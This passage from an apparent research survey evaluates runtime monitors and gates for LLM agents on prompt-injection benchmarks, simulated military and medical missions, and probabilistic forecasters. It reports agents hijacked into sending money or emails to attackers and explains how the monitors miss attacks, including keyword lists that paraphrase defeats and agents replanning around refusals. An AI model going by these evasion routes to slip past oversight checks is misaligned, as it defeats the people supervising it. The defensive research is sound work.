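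| Environment | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 19 of 24 (79.2%) |
| Slack (team messages) | 63.9% | 4 of 26 (15.4%) |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 62.9% | 10 of 46 (21.7%) |
| Travel | 16.5% | 3 of 27 (11.1%) |
| All four | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

An alarm in the banking environment is weak evidence of an attack. Users ask the agent to pay bills and attackers ask it to send them money, so runs with and without an attack both contain transfers that trigger the rule. In the travel environment, the monitor rarely reports anything. Few tasks there involve payments or exports, and the keyword list may also contribute, because it contains "book_" and "purchase" but not "reserve", while AgentDojo's travel tasks ask for reservations.

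The 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall benign firing rate is wide, from 22.0 to 37.8 per cent, because there were only 123 harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the generic rules could sort runs for human review but should not block actions. But if one run in a hundred were a successful attack, only about one in 42 of the alarms sent to reviewers would be genuine at these error rates.

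About 27 of the study's 123 "harmless" runs probably consist of an agent doing, on a user's instruction, what an attacker would want. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that AgentDojo also gives the attacker's goals to the agent as plain user requests, to test whether they are achievable. Debenedetti and colleagues list 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals for AgentDojo, 124 in total, and the number for each environment matches the study's count of harmless runs once one banking run without readable tool calls is added back. Depending on how many of the 27 runs set off an alarm, the alarm rate for ordinary tasks is between about 15 and 34 per cent. For ordinary banking tasks, it is at least two thirds in every case.

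### How early the warning came

A gate can block a harmful call only if the warning comes before or at that call. Of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o, the monitor reported a violation before the final harmful call in 1,012 (52.4 per cent), at that call in 342 (17.7 per cent), and never in 577 (29.9 per cent). Among the early warnings, the median lead was one tool call and the longest was 13.

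The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because an early alarm may be for an action the user wanted, such as an email the agent sent before it came across the attacker's message. The count doesn't distinguish these coincidental alarms from those set off by an earlier step of the attack.

In STAC, 57 chains set off an alarm before the last step and 297 only at the last step, for a total of 354. The headline figure is 347 because it counts only chains with an alarm at the last step, which leaves out 7 chains that set one off only earlier.

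### Other models and other recordings

Kekatos and colleagues also replayed the runs of the other models that AgentDojo recorded without a defence. Across all 22 sets, the monitor flagged between 48.4 and 91.7 per cent of successful attacks, and its benign firing rate ranged from 16.7 to 34.8 per cent, so false alarms are not limited to GPT-4o. These results are weaker evidence about current agents, because the recordings of Debenedetti and colleagues come mostly from models of 2024 and early 2025, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models can behave quite differently under attack. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, the most effective attacks succeeded in about 5 per cent of attempts on GPT-5, compared with 45.2 per cent on the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B.

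The rules did worst on R-Judge, a collection of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. MonPoly's five rules flagged 71 of 301 unsafe records and 44 of 270 safe ones. In most of the unsafe records, the harm lies in what the agent wrote, such as bad advice or leaked private information.

### Why the temporal rules became a keyword list

The rules are supposed to separate approved actions from unapproved ones, and the recordings almost never contain an approval. Searching the tool names, Kekatos and colleagues found none in AgentDojo's 6,899 GPT-4o runs, 6 among the 483 STAC chains, and 2 among R-Judge's 571 records. If a recording contains no approval, ◆approved(c) is false throughout and its negation is true throughout. The monitored formula

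destructive(c) ∧ ¬◆approved(c)

then has the same value as destructive(c) alone. The monitor reports every action of a risky type, as a plain keyword list would. The 70 per cent on AgentDojo therefore measures the keywords, and the temporal logic contributes nothing to it.

Approvals are missing from AgentDojo because each run has exactly one user message, which states the task, and the agent then works with nobody present to approve its proposals. In STAC, the user writes an average of 2.61 messages per chain. A strict search of these messages finds permission in 39 chains, but the permission comes before the harmful step, where it could have justified the action, in only 3 of them.

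Recorded runs do contain approvals when the task calls for them. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Agent-C was tested, requires the agent to get the customer's consent before changing a booking or an order. Out of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs, 1,039 contain explicit permission before such a change. Kekatos and colleagues infer that the generic rules would be useful on recordings of this kind, but they couldn't measure this because τ-bench contains no attacks.

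The same keyword grounding would not be enough for that test, because none of τ-bench's 26 tools records an approval. Customers give permission in ordinary sentences, so the grounding program would have to determine whether "that sounds fine" refers to the refund or the delivery date. RvLLM's weaker models failed at this kind of extraction.

### Errors in the keyword list

Kekatos and colleagues settled on the keywords before measuring any outcomes, but then found and corrected mistakes in them. The approval list had included "ack", short for "acknowledge". Because "ack" also occurs in "slack", the tools `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack` counted as approvals. Each of the 595 calls to these tools silenced the monitor for the rest of that run. The keyword "authorize" had also caused `list_authorized_personnel`, a lookup, to count as an approval.

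A second mistake made the monitor too sensitive. The financial keyword "transaction" matched `get_most_recent_transactions`, so the monitor treated reading an account history as spending money. The two corrections changed the AgentDojo results as follows:

| Version of the keyword list | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.6% | 31.7% |
| Lookups and "ack" no longer count as approvals | 70.2% | 32.5% |
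| Lookups no longer count as risky actions either | 70.1% | 29.3% |

In the Slack environment alone, the first correction raised detection from 40.3 to 63.9 per cent. The authors made the corrections after seeing results, so the improvement in both headline rates calls for some caution, though each correction removes an obvious mistake.

A hypothetical tool named `open_dropbox` would also count as destructive because its name contains "drop". An engineer could avoid such collisions by assigning each tool to a class by hand, as an ontology requires, but would have to do this for every new tool.

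To measure what errors remained, the team labelled 54 tools by hand without looking at the detection results. The keywords gave the right main type for 47 of them. Replacing the keyword types of these tools with the hand-made labels raised detection from 70.1 to 79.9 per cent, but it also raised the benign firing rate from 29.3 to 43.9 per cent. With the more accurate labels, the monitor recognised more of the payments and messages that users had asked for, and the rules had no approvals with which to excuse them. Without approvals, better labels increased false alarms and did not make the monitor better at distinguishing benign runs from those it should flag.

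### Rules about where data came from

Some of the history that the approvals should have supplied is present in another form. Kekatos and colleagues compare two banking runs with the same three calls: `read_inbox`, `get_transactions` and `send_money`. In the first, the agent pays a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history. In the second, it pays an account that appears only in the text of an email. The generic grounding discards the payee, so no monitor could tell the runs apart, which is a case of the insufficient observation that Ferrando's condition describes. Once the grounding keeps the payee p, a rule can use it:

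□ ∀p ( transfer(p) → ◆known_payee(p) )

A payee counts as known if it appears as a sender or recipient in an earlier account record. A similar rule for the workspace environment lets the agent email only addresses listed as contacts or participants in an earlier tool result. The next table compares each rule with the generic obligation it refines, again for GPT-4o.

| Environment and rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
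|---|---|---|
| Banking, any financial commitment | 456 of 576 (79.2%) | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
| Banking, transfer to an unknown payee | 403 of 576 (70.0%) | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |
| Workspace, any export | 220 of 518 (42.5%) | 7 of 46 (15.2%) |
| Workspace, email to an unknown address | 203 of 518 (39.2%) | 5 of 46 (10.9%) |

In banking, the refined rule removed 45 per cent of the false alarms but also 12 per cent of the correct ones. The improvement comes from using the history of the run, since the call `send_money` looks the same whether the alarm is correct or false. Some of the six remaining false alarms may come from the attacker goals that AgentDojo gave the agent as user requests, because those goals refer to accounts with no history. A first payment to a new supplier would still set off the rule, and the team proposes asking for explicit confirmation in such cases.

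Each model had very few harmless runs, so the team pooled the recordings of all models. The refined rule removed 75 alarms in 700 harmless banking runs and 37 in 1,376 workspace runs, and added none. The paper reports extremely small p-values for this, but they prove little, because the refined rule fires only on some of the cases where the old rule fired and so cannot add an alarm. The useful evidence is that the refined rule removed a larger share of the false alarms than of the correct ones.

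The benefit is also smaller when the other obligations stay active, because many harmless runs that no longer trigger the payment rule still trigger another one. With both refined rules, the false-alarm rate across all four environments and all models fell from 29.0 to 24.2 per cent, while detection fell from 69.9 to 69.4 per cent.

A rule is only as reliable as the evidence in the trace, so Kekatos and colleagues recommend treating a payee as known only when the name comes from the result of a lookup the agent itself made.

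### Time windows on invented logs

The three collections record the order of the calls but not their times, so the team wrote its own logs to try out MonPoly's time windows. In one log, a user consents to an export at hour 0, and the consent expires after 24 hours. An export at hour 12 passes, but the same export at hour 48 is a violation. The user consents again at hour 50, and an export at hour 60 passes.

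Another rule forbids a third change to a device within six hours. Checking it requires counting events, which plain temporal logic can't do directly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking facts, notes that monitoring limits on the rate of false alarms likewise requires a logic with numerical aggregation or some finite encoding. MonPoly has a counting operator, and it flagged the third of three changes made at hours 0, 2 and 5.

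MonPoly also gave the right verdict on all 1,400 traces that the team generated. The team wrote these traces to fit the rules, so this result confirms that the operators work as documented. How often real agents act on expired approvals remains unknown.

### Twelve fields for a useful trace

Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event. The middle column below lists invented values for the clinic's permitted fax.

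| Field | Example | What a rule could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | 3 March, 14:05 | Whether an approval has expired |
| actor | referral agent | Who acted |
| tool, action | `fax_record`, disclosure | Which rules apply |
| object, recipient | r17, osei | Whether the approval fits this record and this person |
| source, trust_domain | contact lookup, clinic's own systems | Where the recipient's details came from |
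| approval_id | approval 8841 | Which approval the action relies on |
| session_id | session 52 | Whether a contact was known before the task began |
| state_before, state_after | not sent, sent | What the call changed |

Current recordings supply the tool and the action. They identify a recipient in 38.8 per cent of AgentDojo runs and 58.4 per cent of STAC chains, and an object in about a third of each. No recording includes timestamps, approval numbers, session numbers, states or trust domains. The team argues that these would be easy to record, because the program that runs a benchmark has the information when the call happens. That is plausible for a simulated bank, but in a live deployment the state of another company's server may be hard to obtain.

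Adding the columns would not supply the data for them. An approval_id field in AgentDojo, for example, would stay empty because the user says nothing after stating the task. The team therefore asks benchmark designers to let the user answer the agent's proposals, and suggests combining τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

The schema also has no field for whether a call was only proposed, completed or refused, which a recoverable gate needs to distinguish. The two state fields help identify completed calls that change something, but they can't distinguish a refused disclosure from a failed one, because both would leave the state unchanged.

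### What happens after a block

In a recording, every call that the monitor flags has already run, and everything after it depends on its result. So, as Ray argues about recordings made without a gate, the recording doesn't show whether a refused agent would have asked the user for approval or tried another tool that the keywords miss. Some of the same researchers have also studied monitors in simulated missions, but the replay involves no agent that could respond.

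Neither headline rate therefore predicts how a gate would perform. The monitor raised an alarm on 36 harmless runs, but an agent that asked for permission might still have finished some of those tasks. The monitor missed 577 successful attacks, which is 8.6 per cent of all 6,680 attacked runs. Kekatos and colleagues warn against treating this figure as the attack success rate that would remain with a gate in place, because measuring that rate would require running the agent again with the gate.

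## Simulated missions in medicine, logistics and data protection

In a simulation, unlike a recording, an agent can try something else after a gate refuses its call. Kekatos and colleagues simulated missions for three agents: one plans the evacuation of casualties, one plans military supply convoys, and one handles personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The roles are plausible but invented. With the full checker in its stricter setting, no attack in these missions succeeded and the gate interrupted no harmless mission. Because the team wrote both the attacks and the rules, the results are better evidence of whether the mechanism works as designed than of how it would handle attacks devised by others.

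### Three parts of one rule

Each rule has up to three parts: spatial, temporal and textual. For example, before the evacuation agent shares a casualty's record, the receiving facility must belong to a medical-sharing agreement and someone must have authorised the release. The rule splits as follows:

- Spatial: the record must not be on a server outside the permitted domains, or on one from which open channels lead to such a server.
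- Temporal: someone must have authorised the release of this casualty's record to this partner within a set period, 12 hours in the tests.
- Textual: the rule protects a record only if it contains a casualty's identifying details. An official marking settles this, and without one the checker looks at the wording.

All three parts read the same stream of events. Each event records the time, the actor, the kind of event (such as a tool call or a tool's result), the tool, its arguments and any labels. Because the parts check the same event, a program can combine their verdicts.

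The spatial part treats terrain and computer networks as one graph. Links between places on the ground are measured in kilometres, and links between servers have length 0 within a domain and 1 across a boundary. The "reach" operator, from *Monitoring Mobile and Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), tests whether some path within a given distance passes only through permitted points. Suppose a landing zone must be at least 4 kilometres from any threat. A zone 3 kilometres away across open ground breaks the rule, but one 2.5 kilometres away passes if hills screen every route to it. The same operator tests whether a record could travel to a forbidden server, a check that the temporal language cannot express for networks of every size.

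### Four lawful steps

The main example concerns an aircraft that flies under the protective emblem of a medical service. Such an aircraft may carry nothing outside its medical function. The agent makes four calls:

| Step | Action | What the checker establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests the protective marking | The aircraft holds the marking from now on (temporal) |
| 2 | Plans a route across the forward line | The route is lawful for a protected flight (spatial) |
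| 3 | Amends the cargo manifest | The cargo field still says "cargo", but the free text names ammunition (textual) |
| 4 | Crosses the line | A marked aircraft is carrying ammunition beyond friendly airspace (all three) |

None of the four actions is unlawful in isolation, but together they misuse the emblem. The US Army Field Manual gives displaying the emblem on a vehicle that contains ammunition as an example of improper use, according to a commentary quoted in the Case Matrix Network's material on war crimes. The flight could also be perfidy, a graver offence, but that depends on intent, which a monitor can't observe. The gate refuses step 4 based only on the observable facts.

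### Combining the verdicts

Each part returns one of four verdicts, which Kekatos and colleagues rank by severity:

satisfied < presumably satisfied < presumably violated < violated

The combined verdict is the most severe of the spatial, temporal and textual verdicts. If the spatial and temporal parts return "satisfied" and the textual part returns "presumably violated", the result is "presumably violated". By default, the gate refuses only definite violations and refers presumed ones to a human operator. In the precautionary setting, it refuses both.

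The four values come from an older logic that *Comparing LTL Semantics for Runtime Verification* (2010) introduced for unfinished runs. In that logic, "presumably" means that later events may still change the verdict, whereas in the simulated missions it means that the evidence came from a heuristic, such as a match in a word list. The word can be reused this way because every rule concerns the past or the present state, so no later event can overturn a verdict. A liveness rule, such as one requiring that the casualty eventually reach a surgeon, would bring back the original uncertainty, and each verdict would then need two separate values.

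A related study did add a second value, for a different reason. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of drones whose reports an enemy could jam. Each verdict states both whether a violation occurred and whether the evidence is complete. If reports are missing, the checker returns "unknown" instead of an all-clear. The four values in the single-agent study include no equivalent.

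Simply taking the most severe verdict fails for the aircraft. The rule about cargo should apply only beyond the forward line, but if the spatial part returned "violated" for every crossing, the gate would stop lawful flights too. The spatial condition is therefore a guard, which switches the rule on without being a violation itself. For a rule c:

verdict(c) = "satisfied" if any guard of c is false; otherwise the most severe verdict among c's obligations.

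At step 2 the aircraft is still on the friendly side, so the guard is false and the rule returns "satisfied". At step 4 the guard is true, and the marking and the ammunition produce the violation. By definition, adding a guard can never cause a new refusal. It can cause the checker to miss a violation, because the rule stays off if the checker wrongly places the aircraft on the friendly side.

### One call, one moment

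Time windows measured in steps run out too early if a monitor counts each fact from one tool call as a separate step.

Using clock time fixes the window but leaves a second problem. As Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, explain, MonPoly measures windows by the difference between timestamps, but it keeps separate time points in order even when their timestamps are equal. Suppose one call produces both crossing(a) and ammunition(a), and MonPoly searches for

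crossing(a) ∧ ammunition(a).

MonPoly reports a violation if both facts lie at one time point, because the formula is true there. If the log records them at two consecutive time points with the same timestamp, neither point has both facts, so the formula is never true and MonPoly misses the violation. Writing ◆ammunition(a) instead would help only if the log listed the ammunition first.

The mistake is easy to make. Kekatos and colleagues ran a second monitor on their logs and found, by comparing the results, that their export had misplaced events. They corrected the export before the reported experiments.

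### A trial run on a copy

Some calls are harmful only because of what they make possible. In one attack, the agent tries to open a channel to an outside partner from a coalition server that holds a casualty's record, but hasn't yet moved the record. The gate applies the call to a copy of the simulated world, where the spatial part finds a path from the record to the partner. The gate then refuses the call, so the channel never opens in the original world.

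The copy's predictions can't be wrong in these simulations, because the copy comes from the same model that serves as the simulated world. A live deployment has no such guarantee. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing the state of agents' environments, counts external network services as part of the environment, along with local files and processes. A hospital could copy its own files for a trial run, but not another hospital's server. The hospital would need to model how that server responds, and the gate would miss any effect the model left out.

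Other designs let an action run but delay its consequences. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) validates the effects of a group of steps before passing them on, and reverses or compensates for them if validation fails. This works better for a database entry than for an email, which nobody can take back. *Cordon* (2026) notes more generally that later checks can inspect more of what an agent did but may come too late to prevent irreversible effects.

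### The hand-built missions

The evacuation and logistics agents each faced nine attacks and nine harmless missions. The nine attacks include authority held for the wrong casualty, a landing zone too close to a threat, a missed deadline and the flight with ammunition. An attack counted as successful if it reached the forbidden outcome, and a harmless mission counted as interrupted if the gate refused any of its calls. The results for evacuation were:

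| Checker | Successful attacks | Harmless missions interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Spatial part only | 7 | 0 |
| Temporal part only | 7 | 0 |
| Textual part only | 7 | 0 |
| Spatial and temporal | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal and textual | 4 | 0 |
| Spatial and textual | 3 | 0 |
| All three, default setting | 1 | 0 |
| All three, precautionary setting | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial and temporal, with correct labels supplied | 3 | 0 |
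| Rules on single calls, without memory | 6 | 3 |

The logistics results were identical to the evacuation results, but the team built each logistics attack as a counterpart of an evacuation attack, so the agreement shows only that the same rules work after a change of vocabulary. The data-protection agent faced five attacks and five harmless missions, and the full checker again made no errors.

The single parts look weaker in the table than they are, because the textual part labels the records that contain casualty data and some rules in the other two parts depend on those labels. When the team supplied correct labels to every part, the spatial part caught four attacks, the temporal part three and the textual part two, with one attack caught by two parts. The pairs seem to have run in the default setting, since their counts add up only if a call referred to an operator counts as a success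 for the attacker. The fairest comparison is therefore three successful attacks for the best pair against one for the full checker.

The row with supplied labels tests whether the textual part does anything beyond labelling. For the data-protection agent it didn't, because correct labels alone reduced successful attacks to zero. In the evacuation missions, three attacks succeeded despite the supplied labels. In one, the agent wrote a "sanitised" summary that still identified casualties. The summary could not have been labelled before the agent wrote it, so something had to examine the new text.

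The last row comes from the team's own imitation of AgentSpec, with rules that refuse any release, staging or deletion of a casualty's record. Because these rules don't track earlier approvals, they block authorised releases and miss attacks that depend on the order of actions. The study doesn't include a checker with memory but without the three-part split, which would have been a more demanding comparison.

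Nine harmless missions are few. By the calculation used for SecureGARD, which treats each case as an independent draw, the upper bound on the chance q of an interruption is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/9) ≈ 0.28,

so the true rate of false refusals could be as high as 28 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. For the five harmless data-protection missions the same calculation gives 45 per cent.

### Four hundred random variations

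To get a larger sample, Kekatos and colleagues generated 400 evacuation missions and 400 logistics missions. A program varied the open channels, the distance to threats, the timing of approvals, the wording of records and the position of harmless extra calls. A harmless mission differed from an attack only in the detail that decided whether it broke a rule. The full checker missed no attacks and interrupted no harmless missions. Single parts of the checker missed between 71 and 85 per cent of attacks, and the best pair of parts missed 28 per cent.

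The paper's confidence intervals are consistent with about 210 attacks and 190 harmless missions in each set of 400. With 190 harmless missions, the upper bound on the false refusal rate falls from 28 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. This bound applies only to missions like the generated ones, which are all variations on seven designs by the same team. Testing thousands more of these variations would not show how the checker handles a kind of mission the team hadn't thought of.

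The zero also came after a repair prompted by the random missions. Before the repair, the checker looked up authority under the destination domain's name when the agent opened a channel, but under the partner's name for a direct release. In the hand-built attack nobody had granted any authority, so both lookups failed and the mismatch stayed hidden. Among the generated missions, the checker refused all 33 harmless ones in which someone had authorised a legitimate channel. If that first sample was about the same size as the later one, the false-refusal rate before the repair was roughly one in six, despite a perfect score on the nine hand-built missions.

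### Which parts ran on an established monitor

Only the temporal rules ran on existing monitoring software. The team exported the 18 hand-built evacuation missions as a log with 32 time points and gave it to MonPoly, which reported violations at the same six points as the team's own program. The team gave MonPoly some of the difficult facts directly, such as that a record could now travel further or that an aircraft carried ammunition, so the agreement supports the temporal formulas but not the programs that worked out those facts. A second monitor, DejaVu, found five of the six violations. It missed a late departure for an urgent casualty because the version the team used has no time windows.

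MonPoly checked logs after the missions, while the team's own program checked the temporal rules during them. The team also wrote the spatial checks for TeSSLa, a stream-processing engine, but never ran them on TeSSLa and used its own implementation instead.

The textual part is a fixed list of words that suggest personal details or military material. Nobody measured how often a match is wrong, and the team concedes that an attacker could evade the list by paraphrasing. For example, a manifest that described the ammunition in unlisted words would pass. In principle, a match alone can produce only a presumed violation, but in the default setting the gate also refused the "sanitised" summary, which only the textual part catches. The paper doesn't explain why that verdict was definite, though the official marking on the original record may have been enough.

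The checks added very little delay. On a laptop-class processor, the full checker took 5.2 microseconds per event on average for evacuation and 2.0 for data protection, and 99 per cent of the evacuation checks finished within 13.3 microseconds. Searching for paths took most of the time. These figures cover the team's own programs on small simulated worlds and exclude the language model and the network. A trained text classifier would probably take much longer than the word list.

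### How agents respond to a refusal

In a small test with a real language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters chose the tool calls and received each refusal, so it could revise its plan. Kekatos and colleagues ran 12 episodes in each of four conditions:

| Condition | Episodes that reached the forbidden state, without gate | With gate | Refused calls per episode, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
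| Injected instruction | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2.4 |
| No injection | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4.6 |

If the gate had no effect, a split as lopsided as six to none in its favour would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. Without an injection, the split was one to none, which is too small to show whether the gate helped. The refusals are less reassuring, because the gate refused nearly twice as many calls without an attack as with one, even though without the gate the agent would have reached the forbidden state in perhaps one attack-free episode in twelve. The hand-built missions did not reveal this problem because the team had scripted their harmless calls in advance. The test also provides little evidence about stronger models, which may be better at replanning after a refusal, either to comply with the rule or to get round it.

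A larger test replaced the language model with a simple program that always chose the fastest medical facility and did not know the rules on sharing records. After a spatial refusal it tried the next facility, and after a temporal refusal it requested the missing authority and tried again. Over 400 random episodes:

- Without the gate, the program delivered the record every time and broke a rule in 308 episodes (77 per cent).
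- With the gate, it broke no rule and delivered the record in 340 episodes (85 per cent).
- Of the 308 episodes with a refusal, 248 still ended in a permitted delivery and 60 in none.

The gate added a median of two tool calls. According to the paper, all 60 failures occurred where no permitted facility was within reach, so the program recovered whenever recovery was possible. This is unsurprising, because its instructions contained the right response to each kind of refusal. The 80 per cent recovery rate therefore depends mostly on how often the random draw left a permitted facility available. The paper reports 79 episodes with no permitted facility available, 19 more than the number of failures. Those 19 probably involved records without personal details, which the program could send anywhere.

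In further tests, protection failed when an effect bypassed the checker or when the checker could not identify who had issued an authorisation.

### Forty lines for a new domain

Moving the checker from evacuation to logistics took about forty lines of new content. The team listed the domains where a controlled shipment's paperwork may go, named four kinds of location, wrote three word lists and mapped the names of the logistics tools onto the existing operations. The rules, the graph, the way verdicts are combined and the trial runs stayed the same. The map of tool names serves part of the function that class axioms serve in SecureGARD, since a rule about releasing a record applies to any tool that an engineer has mapped to "release".

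Forty lines is probably close to the minimum, because the team designed the logistics missions to mirror the evacuation ones, so every old rule had an exact use in the new domain. The clinic's referral agent could reuse the rule about authorised releases with a new vocabulary. A daily limit on how many records it may send would also need a new rule, because none of the evacuation rules counts releases.

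## Statistical models of what an agent will do next

A gate cannot prevent a violation that happens because time passes. *ProbGuard* (Wang et al., 2025) gives the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The agent is allowed to turn on the stove and to go to the front door for a parcel, so a useful warning has to come after these steps, while the agent can still get back in time.

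To produce such warnings, ProbGuard counts how often one kind of situation led to another in the agent's recorded runs, then uses these frequencies to estimate how likely the current run is to stay safe.

### A chain with three states

The underlying model is a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and a fixed probability for each move between them. The next state depends only on the current one. Here is an invented chain:

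| From | To Safe | To Risky | To Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Risky | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The unsafe state is absorbing, so an agent that enters it never leaves. This suits irreversible harm, such as sending a patient record to a stranger.

Let sₖ be the chance of reaching Unsafe within k steps from Safe, and rₖ the same chance from Risky. Both are zero for k = 0. For longer horizons, take the first step and then use the chances for the k steps that remain:

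sₖ₊₁ = 0.90 sₖ + 0.10 rₖ

rₖ₊₁ = 0.70 sₖ + 0.25 rₖ + 0.05

| Steps | From Safe | From Risky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 6.25% |
| 3 | 1.075% | 6.9125% |

A monitor that warns when the probability of a violation within the next three steps exceeds 5 per cent will warn in the Risky state but not in the Safe state. Even if the chain is exactly right, about 93 of every 100 warnings will not be followed by a violation within three steps. The operator has to decide whether preventing the other seven or so violations is worth the interruptions.

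The horizon matters as much as the threshold. Over ten steps, the chance of a violation starting from Safe is 5.1 per cent, so the same threshold would produce a permanent warning. With no limit on the number of steps, the chance is 100 per cent, because this chain has no state for an agent that has finished safely. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, use a chain that also lacks this state and conclude that every agent will eventually violate safety if nobody supervises it. That conclusion comes from leaving "task finished" out of the model. They acknowledge that real agents finish and stop, and base their warnings on a limited number of steps.

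### From recordings to a warning

ProbGuard builds its chain and uses it as follows:

1. An expert defines the unsafe condition and the yes-or-no facts on which it depends. For the stove, these are whether it is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the agent's absence has reached the limit. Each combination of answers is a state.
2. The program translates recorded runs into these states and counts the moves. If nᵢ moves start in state i and nᵢⱼ of them lead to j, the estimated probability is (nᵢⱼ + 1)/(nᵢ + kᵢ), where kᵢ is the number of moves from i that the expert considers possible. The added 1 is called smoothing. It keeps a possible move from getting probability zero just because the recordings lack it.
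3. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, computes the chance of never reaching an unsafe state from each state.
4. During a run, ProbGuard intervenes when this chance falls below a threshold θ. It can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

Since the chain is frozen before deployment, the program can do the third step once and store the results. The threshold then divides the states into two fixed groups, so the running monitor is as deterministic as the rule "warn in Risky". The statistics only determine which states trigger a warning.

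For rules with deadlines, ProbGuard also adds the remaining time to the state, so the estimated risk can rise as the deadline approaches. For example, one traffic rule gives a car ten seconds to start after the light turns green and the way is clear.

### Warning times and false alarms

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on simulated driving and household tasks. The driving software, Apollo, combines neural networks with hand-written logic and contains no language model, so the driving tests evaluate the forecasting method but not its use on LLM agents. The table gives the average warning time before a violation, in seconds. A higher threshold means a stricter monitor.

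| Scenario and rule | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2. Stop at a red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| 3. No collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| 4. Stop at a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| 5. Stop at a red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| 6. No collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| 7. Give way in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
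| False-alarm rate on safe drives | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that also flagged every safe drive, so it has no practical value. Only θ = 0.3 avoided false alarms. At that setting, the monitor warns only when the estimated chance of a violation is more than 70 per cent. Four scenarios still had warnings of at least six seconds, but in another, the fourth, the warning came 0.01 seconds ahead, which is less than the 0.1 seconds the monitor needs for its calculation.

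The paper compares ProbGuard with REDriver, an older monitor for self-driving cars. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver's most sensitive setting in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so neither system is clearly better.

The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and carried out tasks from SafeAgentBench:

| Response to a low forecast | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
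|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent in its prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping runs at random would reduce completed tasks and unsafe runs by the same proportion. When ProbGuard stopped runs at θ = 0.5, 69 per cent of the completed tasks and 53 per cent of the unsafe runs remained, so its forecasts are only a little better than chance. Warning the agent instead of stopping it worked far better, with 80 per cent of the completed tasks and 35 per cent of the unsafe runs remaining. The agent often found a safe way to continue once the prompt described the danger.

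Wang and Wei also compare ProbGuard with AgentSpec. They report a 12 per cent saving in tokens but don't give AgentSpec's unsafe rate on these tasks, so the comparison doesn't show whether forecasts prevent more harm than rules about the pending action.

### AgentGuard and the agent's choices

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) uses a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of tool from the result of using it. For each state and tool, the model holds the probabilities of the possible next states. AgentGuard updates these probabilities from observed frequencies while the agent works, and periodically passes the model to Storm, another probabilistic model checker. An operator can ask for the highest possible chance of success or the lowest expected number of steps to completion.

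These answers are bounds over all the ways the agent might choose. Suppose an agent can use either tool A, which fails 1 per cent of the time, or tool B, which fails 40 per cent of the time. The minimum chance of failure is 1 per cent and the maximum is 40. An agent that picks B nine times out of ten fails 36 per cent of the time. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), the successor to AgentGuard, suggests warning when the *minimum* chance of failure exceeds a threshold. In this example, that warning would almost never come, because the minimum assumes that the agent always picks A. A cautious safety monitor would use the maximum.

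A model that learns during operation can follow changes in the agent, but its first estimates rest on very few observations. The same trace can also get a different forecast a week later, so an auditor who wants to reproduce a warning needs the version of the model that was running at the time.

Koohestani demonstrates AgentGuard on RepairAgent, a program that fixes software bugs, but does not report warning times, false alarms or forecast accuracy. AgentGuard requires developers to define the states by hand. TriCEGAR learns them from recordings by finding conditions, such as "at least one file written", that help predict the next tool call. Its procedure for refining the states is unfinished. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to guide a similar abstraction.

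### History that the state leaves out

A Markov chain gives one forecast per state, regardless of how the agent reached it. The state therefore has to determine the probabilities of everything that may follow. This is a stronger requirement than the sufficiency condition for exact monitors, which required the observation to determine only the verdict so far.

The three facts in ProbGuard's stove example fail this test. While the agent is away and the limit has not passed, the state and the forecast are the same after one minute as after nine. Adding a countdown, as in the driving rules, would solve the problem but create more states, each of which needs its own data.

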